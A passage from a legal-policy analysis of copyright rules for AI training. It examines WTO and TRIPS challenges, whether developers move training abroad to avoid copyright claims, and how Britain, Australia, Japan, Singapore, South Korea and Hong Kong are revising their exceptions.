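A complaint would be stronger if the details of the law favoured European companies, for example by accepting licences from European collecting societies as proof of compliance but refusing those from American ones. Article II of GATS, which forbids members to discriminate between foreign countries, could also support a complaint if the EU exempted developers from only a few countries. That duty applies even in most sectors that a member has not opened.

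If a panel found discrimination, the EU could invoke Article XIV of GATS, which allows measures necessary to secure compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with the agreement. It would have to show that it was not discriminating arbitrarily. The WTO dealt with a comparable problem in goods trade when the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body rejected the way the United States applied the ban, partly because other countries had to adopt essentially the same programme that American boats followed. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed programmes of comparable effectiveness. The EU would likewise be safer if it accepted any reliable method of respecting opt-outs or paying authors, instead of requiring every developer to use the EU's register.

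### What the EU–China arbitration adds

Another objection could draw on DS611, the WTO case in which the EU successfully challenged Chinese anti-suit injunctions, court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. The orders concerned patents essential to mobile phone standards and carried fines of up to one million yuan a day, so a company with a valid German patent could not safely enforce it in Germany while such an order was in force. The arbitrators derived the duty not to frustrate protection in other members' territories from the opening words of Article 1.1 of TRIPS, which require members to "give effect to the provisions of this Agreement".

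The arbitrators' reasoning would give a developer's government only a weak argument that the Parliament's proposal interferes with American law by attaching liability to training that American courts allow as fair use. The arbitrators protected owners' ability to use rights that TRIPS guarantees, and TRIPS does not guarantee anyone a right to copy. American courts could still apply fair use to claims under American law, and American owners could still enforce all their rights in the United States. The government could cite Article 7's reference to "a balance of rights and obligations" and argue that each country's exceptions are part of its system of protection. But it would still have to explain why the EU must admit a model to its market because another country allowed the training.

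The award is not much more useful to owners. It would be of little help to a French publisher who complained that Japan frustrates EU opt-outs by letting developers copy reserved works in Tokyo and then offer the models in Paris. Japan does not stop French courts from enforcing French copyright in France. The publisher has difficulty because French copyright does not normally cover copying in Tokyo.

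The award would be directly relevant if an American court barred a European publisher from suing in Europe over a model trained in the United States, because such an order would closely resemble the Chinese ones. But the award binds only the EU and China, and it concerned patents, so a later panel would have to decide whether to extend its reasoning to copyright.

### Do developers move because of copyright?

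Poesen writes that forum shopping is "not merely hypothetical", but he supports this by pointing to differences between national laws. Those differences give developers a reason to move, but he does not name one that has. Recital 106 likewise rests on the assumption that developers could gain an advantage from laxer copyright rules, which is not evidence that any have done so.

In its December 2024 consultation, the British government argued that requiring a licence for all training would make the country less competitive than the EU and the United States. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies could not rely on fair use. Both were arguing for policies they wanted, and OpenAI's statement was about who would build the best models, not where it would train its own.

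*The Battle for Data* (Biga 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, claims that countries with restrictive rules on text and data mining lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. This is plausible for a small company that can only afford to train models in its own country. It is less convincing for a large developer, which can train on Polish websites from a data centre in Iowa. Biga also describes regulation as a trade-off between easier access to data and direct benefits for data owners, but this does not show that developers choose where to train based on the rules.

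Stability AI is a closer example of a developer training abroad to avoid copyright rules, since it was based in a country that requires copyright owners' permission for training and trained its model in one with fair use. The case shows that a company can train outside its home country, and that doing so can defeat an owner's claim. But Stability AI may have chosen the United States because Amazon had the computers it needed there, rather than to avoid such claims.

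Copyright does not seem to be the main factor in where the largest American developers train their models. They still train mostly in the United States, although copyright owners have brought dozens of cases there and Japan's open exception took effect in 2019. Chips, electricity and experienced engineers are the likely reasons. But these developers may also have stayed because they expect to win on fair use, and they might move training abroad if American courts began to require licences for all of it.

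Whether developers move should also depend on the form of the copyright rule. Suppose a training run costs $500 million, including $400 million for chips and power. Avoiding a $10 million royalty would not justify moving to a country where chips and power cost 3 per cent more, which would add $12 million. A court order to stop using a model, or damages on the scale of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, could easily outweigh that extra cost. But moving would not remove every such risk. The settlement concerned pirated books, and Singapore's exception generally does not cover copies that a developer knows come from an infringing source.

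Comparing investment in training sites before and after Japan and Singapore changed their laws, adjusting for electricity prices and chip supply, would provide better evidence. Internal company documents, which courts can order developers to produce, might show whether lawyers had any say in the choice of site. Without such evidence, a government can't assume that a looser exception will attract large training projects. Getty's case in London shows that a government also can't rely on a strict rule to protect its authors from those projects.

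## Whether national training rules are converging

Sag and Yu (2025) argue in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* that countries with different legal traditions are moving towards an "international equilibrium" in which developers may train on protected works without permission in some circumstances but not in all. This is more moderate than a competition among governments to make their rules ever looser, which might occur if developers can train wherever the law suits them. Several governments have made decisions since then, and those in Britain and Australia do not fit Sag and Yu's account well.

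### Sag and Yu's claim

Sag and Yu's survey in the *Emory Law Journal* covers the EU, Britain, the United States, China, Japan, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. They compare whether each law covers commercial training, requires lawful access, and lets owners opt out. They find that the laws differ in form, since some countries rely on fair use and others on specific exceptions. But they argue that the laws converge in substance on allowing "nonexpressive" uses, which copy a work without passing its expression on to an audience. For example, search engines were copying web pages to index them long before generative AI.

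Sag and Yu give three causes for the convergence. The first is the distinction between ideas and expression, which gives every copyright system a reason to tolerate copying that extracts only facts and patterns. The second is international competition in AI. The third is what they call a "race to the middle", in which countries revising their copyright laws tend to choose a compromise over either extreme. They also name developments that could upset the equilibrium, including American lawsuits and licensing deals, and new regulation in the United States and the EU, particularly the AI Act.

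The claim that countries are converging on allowing training in some circumstances is hard to disprove, because almost any law allows it in some. British law, for example, exempts non-commercial research. A stronger claim would be that countries are converging on letting *commercial* developers train without permission, which matters far more to the companies and authors in this dispute. The choice of countries may also make the convergence look more widespread than it is. Rosati points out that most countries have passed no new legislation on the subject.

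### Britain drops its compromise

In December 2024 the British government proposed a compromise, an exception for commercial data mining with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. It asked the public to compare this proposal with three alternatives. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results.

| Option | Share of respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | 10% |
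| Require a licence in all cases | 81% |
| Broad exception without an opt-out | Lowest of the four |
| Exception with an opt-out and transparency duties (the government's preference) | 3% |

The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Many repeated template letters from interested organisations, so the percentages partly reflect how well the creative industries campaigned. But the compromise, an exception that would have let copyright owners opt out, was also unpopular with the companies it was meant to attract. Several large AI developers expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would make little difference. Some copyright owners preferred American fair use to the EU's approach because they expected American courts to interpret fair use narrowly.

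The dispute delayed a data bill as the two Houses of Parliament sent it back and forth. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the Houses settled the dispute by requiring the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. In the report, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out exception, citing strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws.

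Britain therefore still has a permission rule. The government is considering a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research, and could word it to exclude models that generate music in competition with musicians. Such an exception would be easier to defend as a "special case" than the plan the government dropped, but it would not let companies train general-purpose models. The government also decided, for now, not to extend British copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because some providers might leave the British market.

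### Australia rejects an exception and considers a licence

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had suggested that an exception for text and data mining would support research and innovation. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* reports that Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out such an exception on 26 October 2025, saying there were "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI".

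AI companies kept pressing for a change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, describes how companies including Anthropic offered to invest tens of billions in data centres in exchange for the right to train on Australian works. According to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* (2026), however, Anthropic did not seek an exemption but complained that it could not efficiently find the many smaller copyright owners and get licences from them. A collective licence would address that complaint without an exception.

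On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese again ruled out training without permission. He promised legislation that would protect "the artist's control of the price and value of their work". The government expects to publish a draft in early 2027 and is considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing.

A statutory licence would be hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise, because the law would give permission on the artist's behalf and provide a way to set the price. Voluntary licensing would keep the promise, as would collective licensing if owners could choose whether to join. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that the governing Labor party has considered allowing training on local content. Australia now requires permission for training, but it could still adopt an exception that requires payment instead.

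### Smaller adjustments in Asia

Japan has narrowed its open exception through official guidance, without changing the statute. According to the British report, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs considers that Article 30-4 does not cover generating material similar to protected works, or copying datasets that their owners supply specifically for analysis. The agency also reads the article as excluding works that owners have restricted with technical measures, which may include robots.txt. If Japanese courts agree, website owners will have a limited way to refuse training, and the Japanese rule will work more like an opt-out exception than its wording suggests.

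Singapore may face a similar choice. In January 2026, the Singapore Academy of Law published proposals for reforming the country's exception for computational data analysis. It held discussions with people from Microsoft, the Singapore Book Publishers Association and local media companies. The proposals cover, among other things, contracts that prohibit analysis, analysis outsourced to another company, and the exception's territorial scope. The Academy also considers whether machine-readable instructions on a website affect "lawful access". If the legislature made lawful access depend on obeying those instructions, it would in effect create an opt-out. The Academy cannot change the law itself, and for now the exception has no opt-out.

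South Korea has a general fair use defence that, like American law, leaves the courts to decide whether training is allowed. Its wording is closer to the treaties, since the defence applies only if the use neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably prejudices the author's legitimate interests. The British report lists South Korea among the countries still developing their approach to training.

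Hong Kong fits Sag and Yu's account most closely. Its government proposed an exception for both commercial and non-commercial mining, after a consultation that received 62 written submissions. The Standard's *Govt to introduce AI exceptions to copyright law* reports that most respondents other than copyright owners supported the idea. Li (2025), in *Hong Kong eyes bill on AI copyright exception*, names Sony Music among the opponents.

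Hong Kong's exception would let owners opt out, and it would require developers to have lawful access and to keep and disclose records of their sources. According to LexBlog, the exception also would not apply where a relevant licensing scheme was available. That condition would protect existing licence sales better than the EU's opt-out does, because owners who had joined a scheme would not also have to reserve their works. But developers would have to find out which schemes existed before copying anything.

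The Hong Kong government planned to introduce a bill in the first half of 2025. The University of Hong Kong's guide *Text and Data Mining (TDM) Exception* (2025) found no sign of progress even after the legislature's last regular meeting of that year. In December 2026 Hong Kong's justice secretary said that officials had completed a first review of more than 600 legal provisions and were considering new laws or amendments on AI, according to Eastmoney's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026).

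### How far the rules have moved

| Place | Design of the existing law | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Permission rule for commercial training | Proposed an opt-out exception, then dropped it |
| Australia | Permission rule | Rejected a mining exception; considering licences |
| Japan | Open exception | Guidance narrows it; statute unchanged |
| Singapore | Open exception | Academy of Law has proposed reforms |
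| South Korea | Fair use, so open or permission depending on the case | Policy still developing |
| Hong Kong | Permission rule for commercial training | Planned an opt-out exception; no bill by the end of 2025 |

Proposals have changed much more than laws. Japan's guidance tightens an open exception and Hong Kong's plan would relax a rule requiring permission, so both support the idea of a race to the middle. Britain and Australia considered similar compromises and rejected them.

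Lobbyists on opposing sides also doubt that countries are agreeing to allow training. CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, complains of a "fragmented global landscape" and says Britain, Australia and India have restrictive or uncertain approaches. Akritidou (2026), in *Copyright exceptions fall short in the AI age*, writes that countries are dropping plans for exceptions "one after another" and turning to licensing. Both have an interest in this view. CCIA wants the American government to promote exceptions abroad, while Akritidou's article first appeared on the LinkedIn page of IFRRO, a federation of organisations that license copying. Wolters Kluwer, which has less of a stake, also describes "substantial divergence" in national laws.

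The evidence of convergence is stronger for the conditions on training than for whether commercial developers need permission. Singapore, the EU and Britain's research exception all require lawful access, as do Hong Kong's plan and India's proposal. Payment may also be becoming a common compromise. India and Brazil have proposed it, the European Parliament has called for it, and Australia is considering a statutory licence. None of these payment plans is law, though, and charging developers for training would be quite different from the free exceptions in Japan, Singapore and the EU.

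### Competition and the Lisbon Council's figures

Governments worry about losing AI investment. A Hong Kong official defended the planned exception's wide scope as a way to stay competitive, according to The Standard's *Copyright owners get to opt out amid AI law fears*. OpenAI told the British government that it could invest in the United States because fair use protected AI development there.

Biga quantifies this concern in a September 2026 policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. The brief compares the rules in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Germany, Italy and Poland, then estimates how different rules would affect the EU's economy by 2035. In its central scenario, an unrestricted mining exception would add €1.2 trillion to GDP compared with a rule requiring developers to get permission. An opt-out exception would add €942 billion, or 79 per cent of that amount.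 Biga describes the remaining €258 billion as the price of letting owners reserve their works.

The estimates are based on transaction costs. Under a permission rule, a developer has to find and negotiate with every owner, and each one can refuse. Economists call the resulting underuse of a resource the tragedy of the anticommons. An opt-out reduces these costs because the developer only has to deal with owners who have objected, and software can find their objections if they are machine-readable. Biga also argues that replacing the opt-out with compulsory licensing would devalue investments that European developers have already made.

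The direction of these effects is plausible, but the figures depend heavily on assumptions. Biga compares the opt-out with a permission rule that is assumed to slow AI development substantially, and this choice of baseline accounts for much of the gain. The British government found limited evidence on how copyright affects AI development and did not know whether reform would attract significant investment. Its economic comparison in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers only "an illustration of the likely costs and benefits".

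The British report also explains why a single figure for an opt-out is unreliable. The result will resemble a permission rule if owners reserve most valuable works, because developers will still need licences, and an open exception if few owners manage to opt out. An opt-out that preserved 30 per cent of Biga's total gain would be worth €360 billion, while one that preserved 95 per cent would be worth €1.14 trillion.

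Meta paid for the study, as the brief discloses, and would benefit if the EU did not require licences. Its assumptions therefore deserve checking, but the funding alone is no reason to dismiss the result. The study's scope matters more for the treaty question. Biga considers only the copying done in training, not what models produce, and does not consider whether mining is part of the normal exploitation of a work. Even if the €942 billion figure were exactly right, it would not show whether the exception conflicts with that exploitation.

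### What part the treaties played

Governments rarely give the treaties as their main reason for the training rules they choose. Brazil comes closest, since its culture ministry told legislators that mining exceptions fail two steps of the three-step test. The British government says in its report that any exception "must comply" with the test, but does not mention it when assessing the opt-out plan or the broad exception. The British Copyright Council had argued during the consultation that both exceptions failed "every one" of the steps, citing the WTO's music ruling. The government quoted this argument but neither accepted nor rejected it.

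The timing also suggests that the treaties did not cause Britain's change of policy. Britain had the same treaty obligations in December 2024, when it preferred an opt-out exception, as in March 2026, when it dropped the idea. In between, it faced a campaign by the creative industries and a revolt in Parliament. The Australian government's public case was also about culture and control. Rowland, in *Powering Intelligence*, called support for Australian arts, stories and media "a core value", and Albanese described training without the artist's control as theft.

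In Hong Kong, treaty pressure is hard to separate from imitation. The Asia Video Industry Association (AVIA, 2025) says the planned exception would come with a three-step test "in line with international standards". But the responsible bureau defended the exception's scope by citing practice in the EU, Japan and Singapore, according to The Standard's *AI exceptions set for copyright laws*. A government that borrows from EU law may also borrow its treaty language, without deciding for itself what the treaties require.

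The treaties have had a clearer effect on the wording of national laws, which borrow from the treaties' three-step test for copyright exceptions. Japan's exception contains a version of the step on unreasonable prejudice, South Korea's fair use clause contains two of the steps, and EU law contains all three. Courts can use this wording to narrow an exception long after the legislature has adopted it.

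The distinction between ideas and expression, one of Sag and Yu's causes, also has a basis in the treaties. But Britain's report accepts the distinction and still treats downloading a training collection as copying that needs a licence or an exception. According to the report, the treaties have produced "a high degree of convergence" on which works countries protect and which rights they grant, while leaving some flexibility over exceptions. That fairly describes the evidence on training. The treaties explain why most countries start from a right over copying, but not why Japan chose an open exception and Australia chose to require permission.

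Legislators probably hear about the treaties mainly from lobbyists. The Copyright Alliance has made submissions to foreign governments on their AI proposals, and argues that broad exceptions fail the three-step test and that opt-outs may breach the ban on formalities. Legislators may act on this argument for political reasons, since the industry has many voters and famous supporters. There would be stronger evidence of treaty pressure if a government dropped a popular plan because its lawyers thought it would breach a treaty. Such advice is usually confidential, and a plan that lawyers stop early leaves no public record, so the treaties may have had more influence than is apparent from government papers.

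Litigation has had a more visible effect, mainly by encouraging governments to wait. In its report, the British government counts more than 70 copyright cases over AI in American courts, most of them involving fair use, and expects the results to have consequences around the world. It also wants to see how European courts interpret the EU's exception before it decides on its own exception. American judges, who hardly use the three-step test, may therefore influence foreign training rules more than the test does.
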